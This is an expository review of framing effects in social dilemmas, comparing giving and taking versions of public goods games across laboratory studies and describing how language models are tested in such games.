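# Framing and cooperation in commons dilemmas: how people and language agents respond to giving and taking

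## One dilemma described as giving or as taking

In a social dilemma, each person has a selfish option that gives them the best outcome whatever the others do, but if everyone picks it, everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. Commuters who could share a car but prefer to drive alone face such a dilemma, as do crews on a shared fishing ground. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the term this strict definition in 1980, and Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) break it into these two conditions in *The psychology of social dilemmas*.

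Cooperating can mean contributing to a shared resource or limiting what one takes from it. In a give-some dilemma, people start with private resources and decide how much to put into a common pool. For example, when a town funds its fireworks through voluntary donations, residents can watch without contributing. In a take-some dilemma, the resources start in a common pool and people decide how much to withdraw. Fishing is the usual example. A crew does well this year by catching as much as it can, but the fishery is ruined if the whole fleet does the same.

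Giving and taking are easier to compare when the resource is money. Suppose four housemates keep a fund for things they all use, and their landlord adds to whatever it holds at the end of the month. In one house, each person receives $20 at the start of the month and decides how much to pay in. In the house next door, the fund starts the month with $80, and each of the four housemates may take out up to $20 for private use. A housemate who pays in $15 and a neighbor who takes out $5 have made equivalent choices, because each ends up with $5 and leaves $15 in the fund.

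Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent when, as here, matching choices give every player the same payoff. A frame is a way of describing a decision that leaves its options and payoffs unchanged. Someone who cared only about money and calculated correctly would make matching choices in both houses. People in experiments often do not, although the size and even the direction of the difference vary across four decades of studies. Researchers have recently begun to put similar questions to language agents, programs in which a language model reads a situation and chooses actions, sometimes over many rounds.

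### The same payoffs, written twice

The standard laboratory give-some dilemma is the public goods game. Each of n players receives E tokens. Player i contributes some number gᵢ of them to a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally, so that every token in it pays an amount m to each player, including those who put nothing in. Player i therefore earns

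πᵢ = E − gᵢ + m(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where m lies between 1/n and 1. Both limits matter. Because m is below 1, a player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back less than 1, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Because m is above 1/n, the same token pays the group as a whole more than 1, so the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Many instructions state the multiplier instead of m. Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, doubled the pool and divided it among four players, which comes to m = 0.5.

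In the taking version the players start with nothing and the pool starts with nE tokens. Player i withdraws tᵢ tokens, at most E of them. A withdrawn token is worth 1 to that player alone, and a token left in the pool pays m to everyone:

πᵢ = tᵢ + m(nE − (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ))

Pairing each withdrawal tᵢ with the contribution gᵢ = E − tᵢ shows that the games match. With 20 tokens per head, withdrawing 5 corresponds to contributing 15. The private part of the payoff, tᵢ, then equals E − gᵢ. The withdrawals total nE minus the sum of the contributions, so the amount left in the pool equals that sum. Substituting both into the second formula gives the first. Each choice in one version has exactly one counterpart in the other, and corresponding choices give each player the same payoff in both.

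The proof depends on the cap on withdrawals. If one player could empty the whole pool, the taking version would allow moves that are impossible in the giving version.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, give this proof for the game they ran in the laboratory, with n = 4, E = 20 and m = 0.4. They call the giving version Provision and the taking version Maintenance. Their numbers produce these payoffs:

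| What the players do | Giving version | Taking version | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | Each contributes 20 | Each withdraws 0 | 32 each |
| All defect | Each contributes 0 | Each withdraws 20 | 20 each |
| One defects, three cooperate | Defector contributes 0, the others 20 | Defector withdraws 20, the others 0 | Defector 44, the others 24 |
| One cooperates, three defect | Cooperator contributes 20, the others 0 | Cooperator withdraws 0, the others 20 | Cooperator 8, the others 28 |

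The lone defector holds 20 tokens and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool. The lone cooperator holds none and collects 0.4 × 20 = 8. A player who switches from full cooperation to full defection always gains 12 units, from 32 to 44 if the others all cooperate or from 8 to 20 if they all defect, and always lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 8.

The proof covers only monetary incentives. Gächter and his coauthors themselves specify that the versions are the same dilemma for rational players who maximize earnings. After four further experiments, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) argued in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* that the two versions need separate behavioral analysis even though they share a game form. On that view, it is wrong to call the experimenter's change a "mere redescription." The proof still implies that any difference in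 behavior between the versions must come from something other than the monetary incentives.

### Measuring the difference

The cooperation rate puts both versions on a common scale. In the giving frame, it is the average share of the endowment that players contribute, g/E. In the taking frame, it is the average share that they could have withdrawn but did not, (E − t)/E. Where players have only two options, it is the proportion who choose the cooperative one. The cooperation gap is the rate in the giving frame minus the rate in the taking frame.

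Suppose players in the giving frame contribute an average of 8 of 20 tokens, while players in the taking frame withdraw an average of 14 of 20 and leave 6. The cooperation rates are 40 and 30 percent, a gap of +10 percentage points. A positive gap means people cooperate more when giving than when taking. The same result could be reported as a 25 percent smaller pool in the taking frame, which sounds like a much larger effect, so it helps to check which figure a study reports.

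The gap between the frames can be zero even when players behave differently in each. For example, if every player gives half in the giving frame, and in the taking frame half of the players take everything and the rest take nothing, the averages are the same.

### Four things called framing

Studies of "framing" in these games have changed at least four different things, sometimes two or three at once.

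The comparison so far concerns where the tokens start, and therefore whether players contribute or withdraw them. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, call this valence framing. The name can be confusing because "valence" also refers to presenting the same information in a positive or negative light, which an experimenter can do without changing where the tokens start.

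Instructions can describe the same effect on others as a benefit or as a harm. Cartwright and Ramalingam (2019), in *Framing effects in public good games*, varied this description separately from whether players gave or took. Players in the giving treatments began with 20 tokens in an individual project, and players in the taking treatments faced 80 tokens in a group project. Half of each set read that every token contributed, or not withdrawn, would raise everyone's earnings by 0.5. The other half read that every token withdrawn, or not contributed, would lower everyone's earnings by 0.5. All four sets of instructions describe the same game with identical payoffs. An experiment that compares only giving described as a benefit with taking described as a harm cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Andreoni's experiment in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1995) varied only the benefit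 or harm, although later writers have often cited it as evidence about giving and taking.

A label is the name players see for the game, and a cover story is the setting in which the experimenter presents it, such as fishing on a lake or cleaning a shared house. Dufwenberg and his coauthors describe the best-known case, in which people cooperated more in a two-person dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Researchers have used such labels since at least 1974, when Eiser and Bhavnani found more cooperation in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining", according to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*.

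Such results need not come from carelessness, as Dufwenberg and colleagues show with a thought experiment. One person divides $1,000 with another, who must accept the division. The divider feels guilty if she gives less than she thinks the other expects. She may expect the recipient to hope for $500 if the game is called the "let's-split-a-grand game", but only small change if it is called the "German tipping game". She therefore gives different amounts in the two cases, and each choice is reasonable given what she believes. Cover stories can change beliefs in more ways than labels can, since a reader who hears about a lake may also assume that fish breed, even when the rules contain no breeding.

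A default is a value filled in beforehand that stands unless the decision-maker changes it. Fosgaard and Piovesan asked players to enter how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. One group's defaults were zero in all 21 cells, another's matched the others' average, and a third group had blank cells. Defaults also work in taking games. *From self-interest to collective action* (2025) tested pro-social and self-serving defaults on people drawing from a common resource. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* that defaults also shift the choices of large language models (LLMs).

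A default resembles a starting position because money stays where it starts if nobody acts. A housemate who does nothing keeps her money in the house where people give to the fund, and leaves it in the fund in the house where people take from it. The two differ when players have to enter a number. If a player in a taking game must type "0" to leave the pool alone, inertia doesn't favor that choice, and a pre-filled "20" would favor taking.

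### When the game itself changes

Many take-some experiments use a common-pool resource game, in which players extract from a shared resource and each unit taken lowers everyone's return. Comparisons between this game and a public goods game change the incentives as well as the description.

In the extraction game in Montero-Porras and colleagues, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. The reward per token falls as the group's total X rises, and a player who takes x earns x(2.3 − 0.025X). The group does best when each player takes 11.5 tokens and earns about 13.2. But if three players do that, the fourth earns most by taking about 29. If the other three take 25 each, the fourth does best with only 8 or 9, because the resource is so depleted that taking more lowers the value of every token already taken. Selfish players settle at 18.4 tokens each and earn about 8.5.

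In the linear game, the selfish choice is the same whatever others do, but here it depends on their choices. In *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (2019), Isaksen and Brekke point out that people in such games earn the most by cooperating less when others cooperate more, which works against any wish to return others' kindness. The game falls outside Dawes's strict definition of a social dilemma because no single option is best for a player whatever the others do. Van Lange and colleagues use a wider definition that includes it, requiring only that the selfish choice sometimes tempt each person and leave everyone worse off if everyone makes it.

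Contribution games can also be nonlinear. Montero-Porras and his coauthors paired their extraction game with a contribution game in which four players had to contribute 60 tokens in total or lose what they had put in. A player whose 15 tokens would complete the total has a selfish reason to contribute them. The researchers warn that the two games differ in several respects, so a difference in behavior between them cannot be attributed to giving or taking alone.

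When a resource regrows, what people leave today affects how much they can take later. In a one-round public goods game, a token left in the pool pays m and has no later effect. If the fish left in a lake double by next season, each fish left today becomes two, so a selfish crew that expects to return may hold back for its own sake, though it risks finding that others have emptied the lake. Van Lange and colleagues distinguish dilemmas in which the collective harm is immediate, as in a traffic jam, from those in which it is delayed, as in the collapse of a fishery. Delayed dilemmas test patience and foresight as well as willingness to cooperate. An experiment with a regrowing lake can show a good deal about how people or programs manage a commons, but it can measure the cooperation gap only if it also includes a giving version with the same regrowth.

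### Two opposite predictions for people

Ordinary moral psychology offers a reason to expect the gap to go either way.

Harming someone may feel worse than failing to help. A player who withdraws tokens takes away something that was already benefiting the group, whereas a player who keeps her endowment only fails to add to it. If people see the choices this way, they will hesitate more to withdraw than to keep, and cooperation will be higher in the taking frame. Gächter and colleagues note that attachment to the status quo would also favor cooperation in the taking frame, where the public good already exists, because people tend to leave existing arrangements alone.

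The contrary prediction is that people will cooperate more in the giving frame. Giving may feel better than refraining from taking, because the giver has actively done something. Economists call the pleasure of doing good "warm glow" and the discomfort of doing harm "cold prickle". The prediction holds if warm glow is the stronger of the two.

The same person can have both feelings. In the four-player game, a player who cooperates with one token loses 0.6 units, since she gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. Let w be what the glow of giving a token is worth to her in the same units, and c the discomfort of taking one. She contributes in the giving version if w is above 0.6, and leaves the token alone in the taking version if c is above 0.6. Someone with w = 0.7 and c = 0.5 therefore gives everything in the first version and takes everything in the second, while someone with the values reversed gives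 nothing and takes nothing. Someone with both values below 0.6 free-rides in both versions. The gap in cooperation between the versions then depends on how many people of each type are in the group, which may be one reason why different samples give different results.

This sketch leaves out what players think of each other. Gächter and his coauthors argue that a contribution looks more generous to the rest of the group than an equal amount of restraint, because contributing is an act and not withdrawing is an omission. Generosity invites reciprocity, and many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they know or expect that others will contribute more. They may respond less to restraint if they barely see it as kindness. The second prediction could therefore hold even without warm glow.

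The harm prediction also has a weak point, because it assumes that players see withdrawal as taking from others. With 80 tokens in the pool, four players and a limit of 20 each, a player could just as well see a withdrawal as collecting her share.

### How a language agent plays

A language model is trained to continue text, so experimenters describe the game in text and treat the model's continuation as its decision. The instructions state the rules, the payoffs and the form of the answer. In a public goods game, the model replies with a number, and a short program reads it and computes the earnings, which are usually hypothetical.

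*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes the procedure for a game with two options. The prompt describes the model as taking part in a decision-making study with "another participant", lists what both earn in every outcome, and labels the options with neutral letters. It contains no instruction to maximize earnings. The model must answer with a single letter when reasoning is off, but when reasoning is on it writes out its thinking and then states its choice in a fixed sentence. Each decision takes place in a new conversation with no record of earlier ones.

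A language model draws its text from a probability distribution and may answer the same question differently each time, so one reply is not enough to show how it tends to respond. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely continuation. For each decision problem, Foster collected 480 replies from models he ran on his own hardware and 120 from commercial ones. When choices split evenly, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and 9 with 120. A study with 120 replies per frame could easily miss a five-point difference between frames.

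Foster also rotated the letters and the order of the options through 12 versions of each prompt, which revealed that one model was choosing by position. In a version of the game where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 31B, playing one of the two roles with reasoning on, picked whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Each option was chosen 50 percent of the time on average only because it came first in half the versions. A model that always picks the first option can likewise produce a cooperation rate of 50 percent if the cooperative option comes first in half the prompts.

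Some researchers read a model's probabilities directly instead of drawing repeated answers. Montero-Porras and colleagues told each model to return only its choice, switched reasoning off, and recorded how likely the model was to produce each possible number. If a model writes 23 as a 2 followed by a 3, they multiplied the probability of the 2 by that of a 3 after it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, took the ten most likely continuations, kept those that were valid amounts, and computed a weighted average. The method recovers a whole distribution from a single reading, but it can't be used on models whose makers hide the probabilities or for answers that follow from written reasoning.

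In repeated games, the program adds the earlier rounds to the prompt. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the history carried over between rounds of a game, but each new game started with a blank context. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in a similar way in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players and two options, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time.

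With differences that large, a cooperation gap is meaningful only within a single model. Giving one model the contribution game and another the withdrawal game would mostly measure the difference between the models. Testing the same model in both frames is easy because nothing carries over to a fresh conversation, whereas a person who has played one version brings that experience to the next. But a model that contributes 1.5 percent of its tokens when asked to give can show a positive gap of at most 1.5 points, even if wording might affect it more in a game where it cooperated more.

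## Laboratory groups that give or take

Economists began studying framing because people cooperated more in some of their experiments than in others. In public goods games, people put about half of their tokens into the common pool in the first round and still put in 20 to 40 percent by the tenth, although they would always earn more by keeping everything. In laboratory versions of shared resources and competing firms, players move quickly to the selfish outcome and sometimes go past it, depleting the resource faster than self-interest predicts. Andreoni noticed that contributing in a public goods game helps others, whereas each player's choices in the resource and market games hurt others. He suspected that this difference explained part of the contrast, so he described a single game in both ways.

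### The same game as help or as harm

Andreoni recruited 80 students from intermediate economics classes and randomly assigned 40 to each version of the instructions. The students played ten rounds in rooms of 20, in groups of five that a computer reshuffled after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In each round, a player divided 60 tokens between an "Individual Exchange", where a token earned the player one cent, and a "Group Exchange", where a token earned half a cent for each of the five group members.

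Let xᵢ be the tokens that player i puts in the Individual Exchange and gᵢ the tokens she puts in the Group Exchange. Her earnings in cents are

πᵢ = xᵢ + ½gᵢ + ½(sum of the other four players' g)

The others also have 60 tokens each, so each of their contributions g equals 60 − x. Substituting this into the last term gives

πᵢ = xᵢ + ½gᵢ − ½(sum of the other four players' x) + 120

In the first formula, a player gains from what others contribute, while in the second she starts with 120 cents and loses some of it when others keep their tokens. If she keeps all 60 of her tokens and the other four players contribute all of theirs, she earns 180 cents under either formula. Her own tokens earn her 60 cents. The remaining 120 cents come from the others' contributions in the first formula and from the starting amount, with nothing deducted, in the second.

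In the positive instructions, which put the first formula into words, players read that a token in the Group Exchange yields "a return of one half for every member of the group" and that tokens in the Individual Exchange have no effect on anyone else. In the negative instructions, which put the second formula into words, they read that a token in the Individual Exchange "will reduce the earnings of the other players" by half a cent each, that tokens in the Group Exchange have no effect on the others, and that everyone receives 120 cents of "automatic earnings" per round.

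In both versions, the player's 60 tokens started in their own account, and nobody took anything from a common pool. Andreoni noted, however, that the negative version resembles a game in which the tokens begin in the public good, because 120 cents is what a player would receive if the other four contributed everything. This may be why later writers often cite his experiment as evidence about taking.

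Players contributed these percentages of their tokens:

| Round | Described as a benefit | Described as a harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 44.2 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 32.7 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 36.5 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 34.8 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| 9 | 23.7 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| All | 33.6 | 16.2 |

Over the ten rounds, the gap was 17.4 percentage points. In an average round, 34.5 percent of players contributed nothing under the benefit wording and 63.5 percent under the harm wording. In the last round, 90 percent of players under the harm wording contributed nothing. Andreoni observed that cooperation might not have seemed so puzzling if economists had used only the harm wording. He also checked whether the harm wording had made the incentives clearer. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 of the 80 players correctly identified the choices that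 would earn them the most, although by then they had played all ten rounds.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A rank test on each player's average contribution gives z = 3.44 (p < 0.001). That test treats the players as independent, but people in the same room influence one another over the rounds, and Andreoni had only two rooms for each wording. The first round avoids this problem, and the result there is z = 2.17 (p ≈ 0.03).

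The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the experiment's two sessions differed considerably. In the first round of one session, players contributed 58.3 percent under the benefit wording and 22.9 percent under the harm wording. In the first round of the other, they contributed 36.7 and 32.7 percent, a gap of only four points. Over all ten rounds, the gaps in the two sessions were 22 and 13 points.

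Andreoni concluded that the warm glow of doing good must be stronger than the cold prickle of doing harm. Someone who cared only about how much everyone earned would contribute equally under both wordings, because moving a token between the exchanges changes the others' earnings by the same amount under either one. Players must therefore also care about how the act looks or feels. He added that charities seem to have learned this too, since they usually advertise the good a donation does and seldom the harm of not donating.

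His case against purely outcome-based altruism is stronger than his case for warm glow. He measured contributions, and feelings are only one thing that could have changed them. The harm wording may also have led players to expect smaller contributions from one another. Players who like to match others would then give less, even without feeling warm glow or cold prickle. Later experiments measured those expectations directly.

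Isaksen and Brekke confirmed the basic result in a linear public goods game, where people contributed more when the instructions described the effect on others positively. The same change made no difference in a nonlinear public goods game or in a common-pool resource game, where self-interest favors cooperating less when others cooperate more. Harm wording can make people act as selfishly in a public goods game as in a commons, but benefit wording did not make people in a commons more cooperative, so Andreoni's original puzzle remains partly unsolved.

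### Who responds to the wording

Park (2000), in *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, tested whether the effect of wording depends on a person's value orientation, meaning the outcomes they try to achieve for themselves and others. Individualists want to do as well as possible for themselves, while cooperators want to do well for both themselves and others. Participants as a whole contributed significantly less under the negative wording. The effect was strongest among individualists and not significant among cooperators.

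The cooperators' behavior fits Andreoni's argument. People who care about everyone's earnings have the same reason to contribute under either wording, because the earnings don't change. The individualists are harder to explain, since someone who cares only about her own money should contribute nothing in either case. If their contributions fall when the wording changes, they must have had some other reason to contribute, perhaps warm glow or a sense of what the situation called for. The lack of a significant effect among cooperators doesn't prove that they ignored the wording, because the test could have missed a smaller effect.

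In *Further investigations of framing effects on cooperative choices in a provision point mechanism*, Kotani, Managi and Tanaka (2008) applied Park's classification to a game with a threshold. They divided 80 undergraduates in Yokohama into groups of five and reshuffled the groups for each of ten rounds. In the giving version, each player decided whether to pay 60 cents, and everyone received 245 cents if at least three paid and 60 cents otherwise. In the taking version, each player decided whether to take 60 cents, and the group payment to each player was 185 cents if no more than two took and zero otherwise. A player who cooperated alongside two others ended up with 185 cents in both versions.

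Overall, players cooperated 38.6 percent of the time when paying and 35.5 percent when refraining from taking, a difference that was not significant. The small average concealed opposite reactions:

| Value orientation | Players (giving, taking) | Giving version | Taking version | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 27, 30 | 38.0% | 27.3% | +10.7 points |
| Cooperators | 10, 9 | 38.9% | 55.5% | −16.6 points |

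The individualists moved in the same direction as Park's. The cooperators' reversal is a much weaker result, because it comes from 19 people and Kotani and colleagues tested it by treating each round's percentage as a separate observation, although the same people produced all ten. The threshold also gives players a selfish reason to cooperate whenever one more contribution would reach it. The two versions are equivalent in the paper's payoff table, but the translated instructions in its appendix list the payment when too few people pay as 0 instead of 60 cents. If players saw that figure, failure cost them 60 cents more in the giving version.

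Gender may matter in a similar way. Fujimoto and Park reported in *Framing Effects and Gender Differences in Voluntary Public Goods Provision Experiments* that the wording affected both men and women. Men and women contributed at similar rates under the positive wording, but women contributed more under the negative one. A sample with more men, or more individualists, could therefore show a larger gap between the two wordings even if the experiment were otherwise identical.

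### A few words or a full rewrite

Andreoni changed several sentences at once and added a fixed payment. Brandts and Schwieren (2004), in *Frames and Games*, a preliminary paper in a Kyoto conference's proceedings, tested whether a smaller edit would have a smaller effect. In groups of two or four, 144 students in Barcelona each made ten decisions about how to divide 25 tokens between two accounts, without learning what others had done. A token in account A earned its owner 5 cents. Depending on the decision, a token in account B earned its owner 2 or 4 cents and each other group member 2 to 12 cents. At the end, the experimenters rolled a ten-sided die to choose which decision to pay.

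Each student saw one of three wordings. In the public good version, players chose how many tokens to "leave" in the private account A and how many to "invest" in the shared account B. The public bad version swapped the verbs, so players left tokens in B or invested them in A. Both versions described tokens in B as helping others, so the swap changed where the tokens seemed to start but did not turn the benefit into a harm. The third version followed Andreoni. Tokens in A reduced others' earnings, and an automatic payment made up the difference.

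Swapping the verbs had little effect. The differences that Brandts and Schwieren list for the ten decisions average about 3.5 percentage points in favor of the public good version, and none was significant by itself. About the same share of people contributed nothing in both versions, though more people contributed everything in the public good version.

Andreoni's wording had a larger effect, but it differed from the one he had reported. More people contributed nothing and more contributed everything. These changes roughly canceled out, so average contributions were about 1.6 points higher than in the public good version. Even in the decision whose incentives most resembled Andreoni's, people contributed slightly more under his harm wording, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

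Brandts and Schwieren suggested that taking money from someone may stir stronger emotions than contributing different amounts, which could push people toward both extremes. They added that making ten decisions in a row may encourage careful analysis and weaken any framing effect. Their statistics call for some caution because the tests for the extremes treat the percentages from different decisions as independent, although the same students made all of them. In the harm wording, the sample decision sheet in their appendix also gives the damage per token as both 3 and 2 cents, and the automatic payment as both 75 and 150 cents. If the students saw the same sheet, confusion might explain some of the spread.

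### Moving the tokens

Khadjavi and Lange (2014), in *Doing good or doing harm*, changed where the tokens started. They put 160 students in Hamburg into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, with a return of 0.4 to each player for every token in the pool. The instructions spoke neutrally of transferring tokens between a private account and a group account. The experiment had four versions:

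| Version | Pool starts with | Each player starts with | Each player may | Average cooperation, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0 | 20 | add up to 20 | 7.71 |
| Take | 80 | 0 | remove up to 20 | 4.44 |
| Give or take | 32 | 12 | add up to 12 or remove up to 8 | 7.23 |
| Give above a floor | 32 | 12 | add up to 12 | 12.84 |

The last column includes a player's share of the tokens already in the pool. In the give-or-take version, for example, a player who does nothing leaves her share of 8 tokens there. Except where the floor of 8 applies, every version lets each player leave anywhere from 0 to 20 tokens in the pool, so the payoffs match.

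People cooperated at a rate of 38.6 percent when giving and 22.2 percent when taking. This gap of 16.4 points is close to Andreoni's, but it comes from only nine groups that gave and eleven that took. Each group counts as one observation because its members respond to each other for ten rounds. The standard error is about 8 points, which puts the 95 percent interval at roughly 0 to 32 points.

The p-value also depends on the test. A test that compares group averages and allows for unequal spread gives p = 0.056, while a rank test on the same averages gives p = 0.27. Khadjavi and Lange prefer the first because groups varied much more when giving than when taking. In the first round, before players could react to each other, the gap was already about 16 points, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07. The results lean clearly toward more cooperation in giving, but they are not conclusive on their own.

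When people could either give to the pool or take from it, they cooperated on average almost as much as when they could only give, and significantly more than when they could only take. They also chose the most selfish move more often than in the giving version, 45 percent of the time compared with 34 percent, so those who did cooperate must have cooperated more. Being able to take therefore doesn't seem to reduce cooperation by itself. Games that only allow taking may reduce it because players have no visible way to be generous, since the best they can do is leave the pool alone.

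Khadjavi and Lange suggested that this explanation also partly accounts for Andreoni's result because his negative version removed the option to give, but his players could put all 60 of their tokens into the Group Exchange under either wording. The drop in cooperation that he found must therefore have another cause, though the explanation may well apply to Khadjavi and Lange's own taking version.

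Comparing the give-or-take version with the version that had a floor tests a simple form of warm glow. Players start with the same 12 tokens in both and can add the same amounts. If adding tokens is pleasant in itself, the option to remove some shouldn't stop anyone from adding. Yet in the first round, 87.5 percent of players added tokens when they could not remove any, and only 65 percent did when they could. Over all ten rounds, the shares were 75 and 42 percent. Khadjavi and Lange infer that people judge an act against the alternatives, so leaving the pool untouched can feel generous when one could have taken from it. Players without a floor may also hold back because they fear that others will reduce the pool, which the floor prevents.

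In *Destructive behavior in a Fragile Public Good game*, Hoyer (2014) also let players contribute or take. Some relationships deteriorated as players kept hurting each other. The wording affected players' willingness to build a public good as well as the damage they did to it, and positive framing made destructive choices less common.

### Fixed groups and visible choices

Stoddard and Cox (2015) varied the frame, whether groups stayed together, and how much players learned about each other. Their 252 students in South Dakota played 15 rounds in groups of three. In the giving version, each player had 80 tokens, and each token put in the group account paid 0.75 to every member. In the taking version, the account started with 540 tokens, and each token withdrawn reduced it by 2.25. Members divided what remained equally, so each token withdrawn cost every member the same 0.75. Some groups stayed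 together, while others changed every round. Some players saw only the group's total, and others also saw what each anonymous member had done.

At the start, people cooperated more when taking than when giving. This held in all four combinations of grouping and feedback (p = 0.011, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.066), but the difference then became hard to distinguish from noise. Averaged over the whole experiment, the standardized difference is 0.28, according to the Cooperation Databank, a public collection of results from such studies. That is equivalent to about 6 of the 80 tokens, or a cooperation gap of around −8 points. The databank's variance implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −15 to −1, but this calculation treats all 252 students as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because many of them spent 15 rounds reacting to the same two partners. The study's own regressions also show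 no reliable effect of the frame alone on average cooperation.

In fixed groups, players who took and saw individual choices cooperated significantly more than players who gave and saw only totals, by an estimated 21 tokens in a regression. This difference can't be attributed to the frame alone, because the feedback also differed. When players in both frames saw individual choices, the estimated difference was 11 tokens and not significant (p = 0.37).

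The frame had a clearer effect on the spread of individual choices. In fixed groups that saw only totals, the odds of contributing nothing were about nine times as high in the taking version as in the giving version, where free riding was rare. In fixed groups with visible choices, the taking version had more free riding and more full cooperation, and more than half of all decisions in that version were at one extreme or the other. Stoddard and Cox conjecture that such groups form a norm of taking nothing, so anyone who takes even a little has broken the norm and may as well take everything. They did not test this, but it would explain why so many choices were at the extremes.

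Two features of the sample complicate the result. The researchers ran an extra session only for taking in fixed groups with visible choices, because the first two sessions had looked unusually polarized and they had money left. The new session showed the same pattern, which is reassuring, though it would have been better to plan it in advance. The mix of men and women also varied widely across conditions, with men making up 32 of the 45 players in that condition and 13 of the 30 in the matching giving condition. This imbalance matters because the frame affected men and women differently. Taking lowered men's cooperation by an estimated 12 tokens and raised women's by 3. The difference between these two effects was significant, although neither effect was significant by itself.

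### Why the experiments disagree

Results were mixed from the beginning. In his survey of earlier work, Andreoni found one closely comparable experiment, by Schwartz-Shea in 1983, with 85 percent cooperation for a public good and 65 percent for a public bad. Of six other psychological studies, one matched his result, four showed no significant difference and one showed slightly more cooperation in taking. The results of later economics experiments are similarly mixed. A positive number in this table means more cooperation under the giving or benefit version.

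| Study | What the frame changed | People compared | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Benefit or harm to others | 80 | +17.4 points |
| Park | Benefit or harm | | Positive, mainly among individualists |
| Isaksen and Brekke | Benefit or harm | | Positive in the linear game only |
| Brandts and Schwieren, full rewrite | Benefit or harm | About 95 | −1.6 points, not significant |
| Brandts and Schwieren, swapped verbs | Apparent starting place | About 100 | +3.5 points, not significant |
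| Kotani and colleagues | Paying or taking, with a threshold | 80 | +3.1 points, not significant |
| Khadjavi and Lange | Actual starting place | 80 | +16.4 points, borderline |
| Stoddard and Cox | Actual starting place | 252 | About −8 points, uncertain |

The clearest distinction is between changing how the effect on others is described and changing where the tokens start. Harm wording lowered cooperation in most of the linear games that tested it, whereas moving the tokens raised cooperation in some games and lowered it in others. Many experimenters make both changes at once without saying so. *Supplementary information to ‘A Comment on Framing Effects in Linear Public Good Games’* separates the two by classifying instructions as positive if they focus on tokens that players move to the group account or leave there, and as negative if they focus on tokens that players withdraw or move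 to a private account. By that rule, a taking game also uses negative wording if players are asked how much they will withdraw, but not if they are asked how much they will leave. Applying the rule takes subjective judgment, as the supplement acknowledges, because real instructions often mention both.

Two experiments tried to separate such changes and got different results. Cox (2015), in *Decomposing the effects of negative framing in linear public goods games*, separately varied whether people contributed or took and whether the instructions described gains or losses. Taking reduced cooperation, with a larger drop among men, but describing losses did not. When Cartwright and Ramalingam varied giving or taking separately from benefit or harm, neither change affected group contributions. The harm effect is therefore more consistent than the taking effect, but it doesn't appear in every experiment.

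Averages also don't show much of the frames' effect. Cartwright and Ramalingam still saw more individual free riding in their taking version, and so did Khadjavi and Lange, whose players made the most selfish choice 53 percent of the time when taking and 34 percent when giving. In the Barcelona and South Dakota experiments, some of the taking or harm conditions produced more full cooperators as well. The average then falls, stays level or rises depending on how many people go to each extreme.

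Small samples may exaggerate the disagreement between studies. With a standard error of 8 points, as in Khadjavi and Lange, repeated experiments on a true gap of 5 points would mostly give estimates between about −10 and +20. Gaps in opposite directions would then be normal even if every sample responded to the frame in the same way, which is one reason to pool many studies.

Fixed groups add to this noise because members of some groups start generously and encourage each other, while members of others give up together. Stoddard and Cox listed 17 other linear experiments, of which eight found more cooperation in giving, seven found no difference and two found more in taking. Five of the six experiments on their list that reshuffled groups found more cooperation in giving, compared with one of the six that kept groups together.

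Andreoni and Park, who account for two of those five results, changed the description of harm. The apparent difference between strangers, who responded to the frame, and partners, who didn't, may therefore come from what the frame changed rather than from how the players were grouped. Stoddard and Cox varied the grouping within one experiment and found no reliable framing effect on average cooperation among strangers either, though they had only two sessions of strangers in each condition.

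## Experiments that measure beliefs, reciprocity and punishment

Experimenters can learn little about a player's motives from her contribution alone. A player who puts nothing into the pool may be determined to free ride whatever the others do, or she may be willing to match their contributions but expect them to give nothing. A frame could therefore change cooperation by changing what players expect from others, how willing they are to reciprocate, or how they understand the payoffs. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to ask players for more than a single choice.

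### One schedule, many contributions

In the strategy method, participants state in advance what they would do in each situation they might face. Gächter and colleagues use a version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced for public goods games in 2001. Each member of a four-person group makes two decisions. She first chooses a contribution between 0 and 20 tokens, as in an ordinary game. She then fills in a 21-row table with how much she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, rounded to a whole token. In the taking version, both decisions are about withdrawals.

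A random draw then picks one group member. Her contribution comes from her table, and the other three contribute the amounts they chose in their ordinary decisions. If those three contributed 0, 2 and 4 tokens, their average is 2, so she contributes whatever she entered in the row for 2. Nobody knows beforehand whom the draw will pick or which row will apply, so any entry could affect a player's earnings.

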